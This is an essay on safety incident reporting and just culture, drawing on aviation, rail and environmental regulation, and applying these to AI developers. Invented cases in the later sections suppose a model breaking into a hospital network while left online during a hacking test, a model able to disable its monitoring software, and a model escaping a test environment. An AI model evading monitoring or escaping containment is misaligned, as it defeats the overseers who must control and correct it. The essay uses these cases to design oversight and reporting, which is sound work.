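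No one knows how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Reynard concedes that nobody can document an accident that didn't happen, though he thinks it reasonable to say the system has saved lives. The solar plant and the mismatched charts make that plausible. But aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, so it would be very hard to isolate ASRS's contribution.

### Denmark protects its air traffic controllers

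In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were not reporting some losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions. This account comes from SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), which is based on an article by the head of incident investigation at Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider. Pilots were also wary of reporting because journalists could request their reports and prosecutors could use them. The chairman of the controllers' association described the obstacles on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee considered the issue. A new law came into force in August 2001.

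The law made reporting compulsory for pilots, controllers, aircraft mechanics and airports, and set a fine for failing to report. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Officials who disclose a report commit an offense, and the public can't obtain reports under the freedom of information law. An employer may still retrain a controller or take them off duty if the report raises doubts about their competence.

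A controller who causes an incident, such as a loss of separation, is protected only by reporting it, even if a pilot reports it too. Most losses of separation have witnesses both in the cockpit and on the ground, so a controller who stays silent risks being reported by someone else. In terms of the reporting inequality, Denmark cut the penalty for reporting almost to zero, added a penalty for silence, and applied both where the chance of discovery was already high.

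Unlike ASRS, the Danish system sends reports to the aviation regulator. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented at a UN aviation conference, explains that the Danish aviation administration had to ask parliament to change the law before it could offer reporters confidentiality and protection from punishment. In 1975 the FAA could offer only its own promise. A regulator may therefore be able to win reporters' trust without a neutral intermediary if the law binds it firmly enough.

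*Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the international aviation safety network GAIN, records that air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the reform and 980 in the year after. It also records that reports of losses of separation alone rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. On these figures, practically all the earlier reports concerned losses of separation, while most of the later ones concerned events that controllers had not been reporting at all. The 65-fold increase therefore reflects both a greater willingness to report and a much longer list of things to report. The roughly threefold increase in reported losses of separation is a better guide to how much controllers had been underreporting.

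Pilots already filed similar reports before the law, and the number rose by more than 75% afterwards. ICAO gives a total of 3,617 reports for 2002 from all parts of Danish aviation, about 870 of them on air traffic. Many described situations where a plane could have strayed onto a runway in use, and the regulator and service providers acted on that risk.

Immunity was only one of several changes that could have increased reporting. Reporting became compulsory at the same time, and the regulator listed the events that each profession had to report. Naviair wrote to every controller, held briefings to answer their worries about confidentiality, introduced electronic reporting, and set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists who told people what had come of the reports they filed. The evidence comes from the organizations that ran the system and has no comparison group.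 The reform as a whole clearly brought in more reports, but nobody can say how much of the increase was due to immunity.

A Dutch case suggests that fear of prosecution can discourage reporting. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility aborted its takeoff when it saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports then fell by half, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon, and the head of the Dutch air traffic control provider said that it was still suffering the effects. This is one episode, and other causes could have contributed to the drop. But if the prosecution caused it, a promise to waive penalties would not have been enough to reassure the controllers, because the court had imposed none.

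## Which conduct does just culture still punish?

Just culture still punishes people who intend harm or who knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, and most versions also punish people who hide what happened. It leaves honest mistakes unpunished so that people will report them. The American waiver and the Danish law both follow this pattern. The hard questions are how to treat conduct in between, such as a well-meant shortcut, and who classifies it.

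### Why not simply promise no blame?

The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argued that people report their errors only if they trust the way their organization handles blame. Reason's "just culture" encourages people to report, and may even reward them, but makes clear which behavior is unacceptable. He rejected a blanket amnesty because a small share of unsafe acts, such as sabotage, drug use on the job and reckless rule-breaking, deserve sanctions, and employees would find an amnesty neither credible nor fair.

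*Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a guide for hospital executives, states that by 1993 Britain's aviation authority had promised not to start legal proceedings over inadvertent breaches that it learned about only from a report, except in cases of gross negligence. The authority also told airlines that it expected similar restraint from them.

A no-blame rule reassures reporters most, but it lets a reckless person escape punishment by filing a report. Just culture prevents this, but it leaves people who report uncertain how someone else will classify what they did.

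### Reason's tests of culpability

Reason set out a decision tree for judging unsafe acts. Investigators apply it separately to each act, since an accident usually involves several.

1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, this may be sabotage, which is probably a matter for the criminal law.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorized drug? If so, culpability is high, though a medical reason may reduce it.
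3. Did the person knowingly break safe operating procedures? If the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct, the violation may be reckless. If they weren't, the system induced it.
4. Would a comparable person have done the same? If not, the error may be negligent, unless poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains it.
5. If a comparable person would have done the same, the error is blameless. Someone with a history of unsafe acts may still need training or counseling.

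The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of similar qualifications and experience, who sees events as they looked at the time. If the replacement would probably have acted the same way, blaming the original person only hides faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake.

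Reason later wrote that in organizations that have tried this approach, people judge only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events to be culpable. He called this a general indication, and the figure depends on who does the judging. If it is roughly right, most people who report have little reason to fear punishment.

The decision tree leads to harsh treatment of common shortcuts, because a person who knowingly breaks a workable rule never reaches the substitution test, however many others break it too. Marx cites a US airline where more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy. Most of these violations had become normal practice, and the workers didn't realize how much risk they added. If an airline punished every such violation, workers would probably stop reporting them.

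### Marx's three classes

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into American healthcare, put these shortcuts in a separate category. His 2001 guide used four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. By the time of PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he had reduced them to three.

- Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. The response is to redesign the system so that the error happens less often or does less damage.
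- At-risk behavior is a shortcut that the person believes is justified. A nurse may skip the second identity check because she knows the patient. The response is coaching, along with changes to whatever made the shortcut attractive.
- Reckless behavior is a choice to put others in harm's way, like driving drunk. The response is punishment.

Marx judges conduct by the choice a person made, regardless of the outcome. His guide describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses penalty points for medication errors, 5 if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job, so a careful nurse whose slip killed a patient was at risk, while an intoxicated nurse who got lucky might score between 10 and 20. In another of his examples, a laboratory technologist forged a colleague's initials on a required second check to avoid a supervisor she disliked.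 She issued the right blood and nobody was hurt, but Marx still calls her conduct reckless. On this view, a near miss deserves protection if it was an honest mistake, not because it did no harm.

Negligence, which means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed, fits awkwardly into the three classes. Most employers punished it when Marx wrote his guide. One argument against punishing it is that a threat can't deter people who don't realize it applies to them. Marx also quotes the American Law Institute's opposing argument, that the prospect of punishment gives people another reason to take care before they act. He thought the lessons from reports were worth more than this deterrence, and pointed to aviation and industrial safety programs in which accidents had fallen sharply. Those programs also rewarded safe behavior, so the falls don't show what leniency achieved by itself.

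The boundary between at-risk and reckless behavior can also change. Everyone would call it reckless for a surgeon to operate without scrubbing. But Marx estimated that on ward rounds, doctors followed hand-washing standards only about half the time, and hospitals tolerated the lapses. He says a hospital can declare a shortcut reckless, but if it fails to act, its staff will soon go back to treating it as normal.

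### The European Union's aviation rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, wrote just culture into law. Under its definition, a just culture does not punish people for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but it does not tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts.

The regulation set up a mandatory reporting channel and a voluntary one. Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers, ground handlers and some others must report listed types of event within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency. The voluntary channel is open to other staff and covers anything else the reporter regards as a hazard. Employers must pass on voluntary reports that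 may involve a real or potential safety risk.

Authorities and employers may not use reported information to attribute blame or liability. Governments may not start proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they know about only from a report. In disciplinary and administrative proceedings, nobody may use a report against the person who made it or anyone it mentions, and employers may not penalize those people on the basis of the report.

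These protections have two exceptions. The first is willful misconduct. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, where the conduct causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary negligence falls well short of this. The regulation's preamble adds that people who had a duty to report an event and intentionally didn't should lose their protection and face penalties, even if somebody else's report mentions them.

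Protection for at-risk behavior is less certain. If a mechanic knowingly skips a step, the violation is not inadvertent, so the government's promise not to start proceedings seems not to apply. The limits on using the mechanic's report would still apply unless someone decided that skipping the step was willful misconduct. The ASRS waiver has a similar gap because it covers only inadvertent violations.

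The regulation also leaves national criminal law in place, and each country decides how to handle private lawsuits. Governments may extend the protections to criminal and civil cases but don't have to. In its review after five years, the European Commission found that the regulation had led to more and better reports, but that countries had difficulty applying the just culture provisions.

### Who gets to draw the line?

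In *Just culture*, Sidney Dekker (2008), then a professor of aviation at Lund University, argued that these schemes concentrate on the wrong question. In his view, no act is culpable in itself, and people make it culpable afterward by choosing one description of it over others. When three patients of a surgeon in New Zealand died, prosecutors described the deaths as manslaughter. The deaths could also be described as the result of the surgeon's poorly supervised move between countries, or of the hospital providing medical students as assistants instead of junior doctors, and each description points to a different remedy.

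Dekker argues that Reason's questions don't settle which conduct to punish, because each one requires someone to make a further judgment, such as what counts as a workable procedure or a deficiency in training. A law that protects reporters except in cases of gross negligence has the same weakness, since the state that promises protection also decides, through its courts, what counts as gross negligence.

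Dekker illustrates the damage a prosecution can do with the crash of an Ansett airliner near Palmerston North, New Zealand, in June 1995. Four people died and the pilots survived. Accident investigators gave the cockpit voice recorder to prosecutors, who were pursuing manslaughter charges. Pilots tried to stop the police from using it, but lost in court after arguing that recorders existed only for safety and education. Pilots then began disabling the recorders on their own flights, and the country eventually changed its law to restrict the use of recordings. Dekker doesn't say how many pilots did this, and a recorder is not a voluntary report. But like the drop in Dutch controllers' reports, the case suggests that a single prosecution can deprive investigators of information about many other flights.

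Some people in aviation defend prosecution. After badly packed oxygen generators caused the 1996 ValuJet crash, which killed 110 people, the editor of *Aviation Week* wrote that workers needed some fear of being prosecuted. Dekker answers that such threats deter people from reporting errors, not from making them. His argument is convincing for slips but much less so for deliberate choices, which a threat can influence.

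A more practical reply is that organizations need some line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, even a disputed one. Robert Wachter, a physician who interviewed Dekker for PSNet, had always understood just culture as a way to fix systems while still marking some behavior as unacceptable. Dekker accepts that people can make such judgments and denies only that they discover a fact about the act. A good test can still limit the discretion of whoever decides. A prosecutor has less discretion when the test is "Would comparable colleagues have done the same?" than when it is "Was this gross negligence?" The first test also brings in the views of fellow professionals, as Dekker recommends.

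Dekker also considers who else could decide which conduct to punish. In some countries, a judge reviews a prosecutor's case before it goes ahead. Others place a prosecutor with aviation experience inside the regulator, although a regulator that contributed to an accident may prefer to blame a pilot. Professional disciplinary boards know the work but may punish a member to protect the profession's reputation. The EU regulation takes the more modest step of requiring aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how they will balance justice against the supply of safety information.

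Dekker's objection seems strongest as a warning that a promise not to punish honest mistakes may not reassure controllers, even if the authorities keep it. A controller who made an honest mistake may still fear that a prosecutor will call it gross negligence, and a small chance of that can discourage reporting as much as a small chance of a broken promise. Clearer criteria would reduce this fear, as would naming in advance a decision-maker whom controllers trust.

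### Three invented AI cases

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer sets up a sealed environment for a hacking test, picks the wrong network option and leaves the model connected to the internet. The engineer notices the next morning and reports it. This is human error. If the setup screen shows two options with nearly identical names, colleagues would probably admit they could have made the same mistake. The developer should change the default and add an automatic check that blocks the test while a connection is open. It would still be human error if the model had broken into a hospital's network overnight. If the engineer had deliberately left the connection open to download software, meaning to close it later, that would be at-risk behavior.

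In the second case, a team must repeat a two-week safety test on the final version of a model, but the launch is one week away. The team relies on results from an earlier version and launches on time. Under Reason's third question, the team knowingly broke a rule, but nobody could have followed it and met the launch date, so whoever set the date shares the responsibility. Marx would probably call the team's choice at-risk if it sincerely believed the two versions hardly differed. If an early run had shown a warning sign, or if someone recorded the test as complete, the choice looks reckless, much like the forged initials. Coaching the team will achieve little if the next launch has the same schedule.

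In the third case, an executive learns that a model can disable its monitoring software, then orders staff to leave the finding out of a report to the regulator. The executive may not want anyone to be harmed, but has knowingly hidden a serious risk. No version of just culture described here would protect that choice. Even an airline policy that Marx praises for its openness lists failure to report as one of only three exceptions to its promise of no blame.

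The executive will probably say that the test was flawed, which is sometimes true. A written explanation from the time, or a request for independent evaluators to repeat the test, would support that defense, but an order to delete the result would undermine it. Staff who report the order should keep their protection. An employee who obeyed and stayed silent is harder to judge, since refusing might have meant losing the job.

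### Why a company is harder to judge than a person

Reason designed his tree for the acts of individuals, and several of its questions work badly for a company. It's often unclear what a company knew. One engineer may know that a test machine is online, and another may know that the model will try to break into whatever it can reach, without anyone knowing both. The behavior of AI systems also complicates this. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn that there may be no single truth about what happened between the people and the agent.

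The substitution test can also excuse too much. If any engineer would have made the same mistake, attention moves to the employer, which controls the tools, training and deadlines. A frontier developer has no employer above it to examine. Because there are few such companies and they compete under similar pressures, they could all skip the same check, and each would pass the test. A regulator that discovered this should probably set a standard for the whole industry, and should not treat the practice as acceptable.

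The case for forgiving inadvertent errors is weaker for companies than for individuals. Punishing an engineer for a slip may do little to prevent the next one, but a company can prevent slips by spending money on more reviewers or automatic checks, for example. This is why Arlen and Kraakman would still impose a reduced penalty on a company that monitors, investigates and reports as it should. The same event can therefore be a blameless error by the engineer and a failure by the company to spend enough on safety.

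Companies also have a stake in how they classify their staff's conduct. A developer facing a fine might call the engineer reckless to put the blame on one person, or call an executive's decision a system failure so that nobody is held responsible. The EU regulation gives aviation workers some protection against this by requiring employers to consult staff representatives when they write their just culture rules, and each country to designate a body to which workers can complain. Neither measure helps much when the person at fault runs the company. In the third case, the executive may outrank everyone who would apply the policy, which leaves the judgment to the board or somebody outside the company.

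## Does aviation protect companies that report, or only their staff?

American aviation regulation protects both companies and staff who report, but a company has to fix the problem before the FAA will close the case. Duties to report AI incidents fall mainly on companies, so the FAA's dealings with airlines and manufacturers are a closer precedent for AI than ASRS, which protects individuals such as pilots and controllers. The record of those dealings is much more mixed than that of ASRS.

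### Relief from a fine in exchange for a repair

The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program lets airlines, repair shops, flight schools and other certified companies report their own apparent violations. The current rules are in FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). The FAA will accept a disclosure if it meets five conditions:

- The company notifies the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation, and before the FAA learns of it some other way.
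- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
- It does not raise a reasonable question about whether the company is qualified.
- The company stopped the violation immediately, in a way that satisfies the FAA.
- The company has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" with a schedule and a later self-audit to check that it worked.

Suppose an airline discovers on a Monday morning that it has missed an inspection on one plane. It grounds the plane and notifies its FAA inspector by Tuesday morning. Once the FAA accepts the notice, the airline has 10 business days to send a written report on the root causes and the repair, or 30 calendar days if the fix takes longer to plan. The inspector can ask for changes and monitors the work. If the inspector and the manager of the inspector's office are satisfied at the end, the FAA closes the case and takes no action. If the airline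 doesn't carry out the repair, the FAA can reject the report and start enforcement.

Companies cannot use the program for failures, malfunctions and defects that other rules already require them to report. The FAA also ordinarily refuses disclosures that a company makes during an inspection, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident. This is closer than the ASRS waiver to what Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

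If the FAA rejects a company's report under the program, it may use everything in the report as evidence, unless it rejected the report because there was no violation. Even a small chance of rejection can therefore keep a company silent, just as the chance of a broken promise can. Clear conditions reduce the risk of rejection, but several of the program's conditions depend on whether an inspector is satisfied. The FAA does limit publicity by not releasing properly labeled disclosures to the public.

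### A committee with a seat for the union

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994, takes reports from employees. A committee reviews them, with one representative each from the company, the union and the FAA. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA generally won't use it to punish the employee, though the committee may recommend more training. The program excludes crimes, substance abuse, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

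In March 2025 the FAA listed 767 programs at 262 operators, which usually have separate programs for pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and flight attendants. These counts don't show how often employees use the programs. The FAA's *Active ASAP Participants* (2023) includes the Mayo Clinic and Madison Square Garden, which both operate aircraft.

ASAP can also protect the employer. If an employee's report reveals a violation by the airline, the FAA can still accept a voluntary disclosure from the airline, even though the agency already knows about the violation. Without this exception, an airline would lose its own relief from penalties whenever an employee reported first, and would have a reason to discourage reporting.

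The company's disclosure program protects employees less than their own reporting program does. It covers an individual only if deficient company procedures led to the violation, the individual told the employer immediately, and the employer immediately told the FAA. So a mechanic who reports promptly can lose this protection if a manager delays telling the FAA. An engineer at an AI developer would be in much the same position under a law that protected only companies that report.

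### Fewer penalties, whoever finds the violation

Since 2015, the FAA's Compliance Program has encouraged inspectors to respond to many violations with counseling, training or better procedures. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), an audit for the US Congress, inspectors can do this only if the company or person is willing and able to comply. They must still refer a case to the FAA's lawyers if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if it created an unacceptable risk, or if the violator failed to complete an agreed repair.

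The program applies however the FAA learns of a violation. In the reporting inequality, it therefore lowers f, the penalty for a company that stays silent and gets caught, as well as r. If a company now expects a training course instead of a fine when caught, a promise to waive the fine gives it little reason to come forward. The effect was probably modest, because the FAA mostly cut back on mild measures. Administrative actions, such as warning letters, fell from over 6,000 in fiscal year 2012 to under 2,000 in 2019, while legal enforcement, such as fines and suspensions, fell only slightly.

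Leniency may also make companies more open in ways the inequality leaves out. Officials in six of the seven FAA field offices that GAO interviewed said getting companies to cooperate had become easier. AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, reported that interviewees gave examples of companies that no longer felt the need to hide things. GAO warned that its interviews, which included eight companies and other regulated organizations, could not represent the whole industry.

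Nobody had established whether the program made flying safer. GAO recommended an evaluation in 2020, and the FAA agreed. When GAO checked again in June 2025, some FAA offices still reported that they could not measure the program's effectiveness in maintaining compliance. The program is the best-known example of a regulator replacing penalties with cooperation, and there is plenty of evidence that penalties fell but very little about how compliance or safety changed afterward.

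### Southwest Airlines and the missed inspections

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed these inspections. *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, describes what Southwest did next.

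Southwest told the FAA's lead maintenance inspector the following day. The rules required the airline to ground the 46 affected planes, but the inspector didn't order this. He encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would spare it a penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19. Southwest stated that it had by then inspected or grounded every plane. In fact, the planes made 1,451 flights in the eight days after the first notice, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

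Disclosure did reveal a problem that the FAA had missed. Its inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for following such safety orders since 1999, although one of them had raised concerns in 2003. But the FAA kept accepting the airline's disclosures without making sure that it had fixed the underlying problem. Southwest had violated four different safety orders eight times since December 2006.

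The inspector general blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the airline and the FAA office that oversaw it. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. One inspector could accept a disclosure and close it without a manager's review. The Southwest manager responsible for the airline's disclosures had recently been an FAA inspector under the same lead inspector, and had moved from the FAA to Southwest in two weeks.

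Two other FAA inspectors reported what was happening. One of them lost oversight duties for five months after an unsubstantiated anonymous complaint, while the lead inspector only moved to another FAA office. An internal review had identified the lead inspector's role by April 2007, but the FAA took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. A congressional committee held a hearing in April 2008. The FAA proposed a fine of more than $10 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

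The FAA agreed to several reforms:

- A manager must approve each disclosure before the FAA accepts it and again before closing it.
- A senior airline official must sign off on each disclosure.
- Inspectors must check whether the company fixed the cause of any earlier, similar violation. A 2012 law strengthened this check.
- Former inspectors must wait two years before representing an airline they inspected.

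It refused to rotate lead inspectors between airlines. It objected to making inspectors' families move and estimated the cost at $12 million a year for the lead inspectors alone. It also only partly accepted a proposal for an independent body to investigate its own employees' safety concerns.

The reforms did not prevent a repeat. An investigation by the FAA's audit office later found that the office overseeing Southwest had wrongly accepted several events as voluntary disclosures, including two accidents in 2019. The oversight office had also let Southwest fly 88 secondhand planes knowing that required inspections were incomplete. One possible reason is that the second signature comes from a manager in the inspector's own office. That manager can catch one inspector's bad judgment but is less likely to catch a habit the whole office shares.

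### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's failure was concealment. Two of its 737 MAX planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' input. According to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, a 2026 ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the planes crashed because pilots were unfamiliar with the changes. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about these changes.

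The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021. On the same day, it filed an agreement to defer the prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility. The agreement was to last three years and did not require an independent monitor. A panel called a door plug came off another 737 MAX in flight, two days before the agreement was due to expire, according to the families' lawyer in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In May 2024, the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud.

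Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 the trial judge rejected the plea deal, partly because of how an independent monitor would be chosen. In May 2025, the Justice Department instead agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion, including fines, compensation for families and spending on its own safety and quality work, and would choose its own compliance consultant. The judge dismissed the charge that November. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he found the families' arguments against dismissal compelling but concluded that he could not block it.

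The appeals court rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026, ruling that the department had not violated their rights as crime victims and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no conviction on the charge, although prosecutors can refile it if the company breaches the new agreement.

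This case can't show whether lenient treatment would have persuaded Boeing to disclose the changes. The FAA has a separate disclosure program for manufacturers, but forgiving honest mistakes does little to influence people who deliberately mislead a regulator. The case is better evidence about the penalty for concealment. Boeing was penalized only after two crashes had exposed the concealment, and it then spent more than four years negotiating over the penalty. Another company might reasonably conclude that concealment would probably go unnoticed, and that it could negotiate the penalty if it were caught.

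The FAA relies on manufacturers to be candid about mistakes, and it also authorizes some companies to run tests and issue approvals on its behalf. The FAA's *AVS Workforce Plan FY 2026* (2026) describes adding engineering staff to strengthen oversight of these arrangements. A regulator without its own experts has trouble noticing when a company's account is incomplete.

### Checking the repair at an AI developer

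Southwest and Boeing both received leniency in exchange for promised improvements, and each time the authority learned too late that the improvements were inadequate. A regulator should probably waive an AI developer's fine only after someone other than the developer has tested the repair. Suppose a developer reports that a model escaped from a test environment through a misconfigured network. If the developer corrected only that environment, the same fault would remain in others. An outside evaluator could attempt the same escape in a sample of environments, and the regulator could withhold the waiver until the evaluator was satisfied. A second escape with the same root cause would then count against the developer, much as a recurring problem can now count against an airline.

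The person who approves the repair also needs some independence from the developer. There are so few frontier developers that many of an AI regulator's staff might have worked for one or hope to. Rotating inspectors would cost less than at the FAA because there would be fewer to move, but experts who could replace them might be scarce. Having a separate office make the final decision would help, provided that office could examine the evidence itself.

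AI developers mostly lack the unions that helped aviation run its staff programs. A union can speak for an employee whom a manager wants to call reckless, and its representative on the committee does not answer to management. But ASAP can operate without a union. The agreement that sets up a program needs a union's signature only where employees have a union, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program*, and it can include an outside facilitator. ACSF acts as facilitator for small operators, two of which joined in February 2026, according to AviationPros' *Rainbow Helicopters and Flightstar Join ACSF Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2026).

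A facilitator can organize the process but doesn't necessarily represent the staff. Employees at an AI developer could elect someone to take the union's seat, though that person would need protection from dismissal and access to independent advice. Without a staff representative, the committee would consist only of the company and its regulator, and closeness between an airline and its regulator caused the trouble at Southwest.

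## What happened when other industries protected or rewarded self-reporting?

Protection from punishment has brought in reports in several industries, but usually when people were also under other pressure to report. American polluters were more likely to report themselves after inspectors had visited, and price-fixers confess partly because a partner might confess first. Where protection required employers' consent, as on the railroads, most employers refused.

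### Railroads could refuse to take part

In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, started the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), modeled on ASRS. An engineer who exceeds a temporary speed limit can report it to NASA, usually within three working days. NASA removes the names and sends the report to a team of managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector, who look for the cause and recommend a fix. According to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), neither the railroad nor the FRA punishes the engineer, and the FRA generally doesn't punish the railroad either. The protection does not cover injuries, larger accidents, sabotage, alcohol use or spills of hazardous material.

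The FAA could waive its own penalties without the airlines' consent. C3RS also limits what the employer may do, so each railroad has to sign an agreement with the FRA and any unions involved. By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 railroads had joined, and they employed about 23% of eligible workers. None of the seven largest (Class I) freight railroads took part.

GAO asked 14 railroads outside the program why they had not joined. Ten, including all seven Class I railroads, had their own reporting systems. Six disliked the limits on discipline. Five complained that reports arrived too late to be useful, because NASA holds each one for at least 30 days to protect the sender. Five doubted that the system was confidential, and one small railroad said it had too few employees and incidents to keep anyone's identity secret. GAO did not choose the 14 to represent the whole industry, and companies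 may not give an auditor all their reasons.

The large railroads particularly wanted to discipline repeat offenders. Their trade association argued that aviation's system, ASRS, allows this for workers who report the same violation more than once in five years, according to Fortune's *Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (2023). That isn't quite right, because a pilot loses the ASRS penalty waiver over an earlier FAA finding, not an earlier report.

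Still, some workers seem to use C3RS to avoid discipline. At one participating railroad, 8 to 10% of reports concerned events that managers already knew about and for which discipline was pending. The review team spent most of its meetings deciding whether those workers qualified for protection, which left less time for finding out what had gone wrong.

In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The next month, the Class I railroads promised to join C3RS. Norfolk Southern began a partial trial a year later, and BNSF followed with a one-year pilot for its dispatchers, as Stephens (2024) reported in *BNSF dispatchers join FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*. Talks between the railroads, the unions and the government then reached an impasse, and the FRA disbanded the working group in 2025, according to CBS News' *Railroad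 companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* had 21 entries on August 24, 2026, and Norfolk Southern's pilot was the only one from a Class I freight railroad. The 2022 total was 23, but that included six small railroads that shared one agreement. If those six count as one, the list has grown from 18 to 21. According to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*, a bill introduced in February 2026 would require all Class I railroads and Amtrak to participate for two years.

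Workers may not trust a reporting system even after their employer joins it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial for engineers and conductors at three terminals. Members of the review teams said that workers doubted the promises of confidentiality and protection, and that many reports contained too little detail to analyze easily. The railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, and this pilot was also scheduled to last a year. The evaluators talked to review teams and safety managers, so the accounts of workers' doubts are secondhand.

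Amtrak's experience suggests how a harsh discipline policy can undermine a protected reporting channel. Its unions temporarily withdrew from C3RS during a bitter contract dispute, when the company also had a new zero-tolerance safety policy. In April 2016, while the unions were out, an Amtrak train hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers. Investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions and thought a program like C3RS could have prevented the crash, although nobody knows whether workers would have reported those conditions.

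The evidence that C3RS prevents accidents is weak. CBS News cites an FRA analysis in which accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railroads after they joined, compared with 3% at others over the same period. But *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar et al., 2024) found that members' accident rates were lower only in some cases and not consistently over time, and it could not rule out the effects of other safety measures. Members also chose to join, and many are passenger railroads, which operate very differently from large freight companies.

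There is better evidence for the more modest claim that C3RS helps railroads find problems. Managers or review teams at seven of the eight participating railroads that GAO interviewed said it had alerted them to problems they would not otherwise have known about. On one freight railroad, reports revealed that crews were breaking a temporary speed restriction, and managers took steps to stop it.

### Polluters responded to leniency and to inspections

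The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted an Audit Policy in 1995 that reduces or waives penalties for some violations that companies report themselves. The company must discover the violation through its own systematic checks, report it to the EPA within 21 days and correct it, in most cases within 60 days. It must also report the violation before a regulator would probably have found it anyway. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm and those discovered through monitoring the law already required. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008).

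Many of these were paperwork violations, such as failing to report chemical emissions, though some facilities admitted to shipping hazardous waste to unauthorized sites. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compares all 551 companies that used the policy over two years with a random sample of 551 that regulators caught. Companies tended to use the policy more for failures to report than for more serious violations of emissions limits or permits.

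One likely reason, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, is that investigating a problem may make it easier for a regulator to find, or companies may at least believe it does. Investigating can also take a huge amount of work. To comply at its Texas facilities, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks. A company may therefore look harder for missing forms than for violations that would be expensive to fix.

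Companies seem to have come forward both because the EPA was lenient and because they expected inspections. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and also if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In the reporting inequality, enforcement raises the chance of discovery and immunity lowers the penalty for reporting. The EPA sometimes used the two together. For example, before it began inspecting small steel mills more often, it wrote to them inviting them to disclose violations.

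The study of 551 self-reporting companies, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy. This may be because its control group consisted of companies that regulators had caught. Many of them had presumably been inspected, which would make it hard to see whether inspections also prompt disclosure. Short and Toffel's result has a weakness too, because inspectors tend to visit facilities they suspect, and those facilities may simply have more to disclose.

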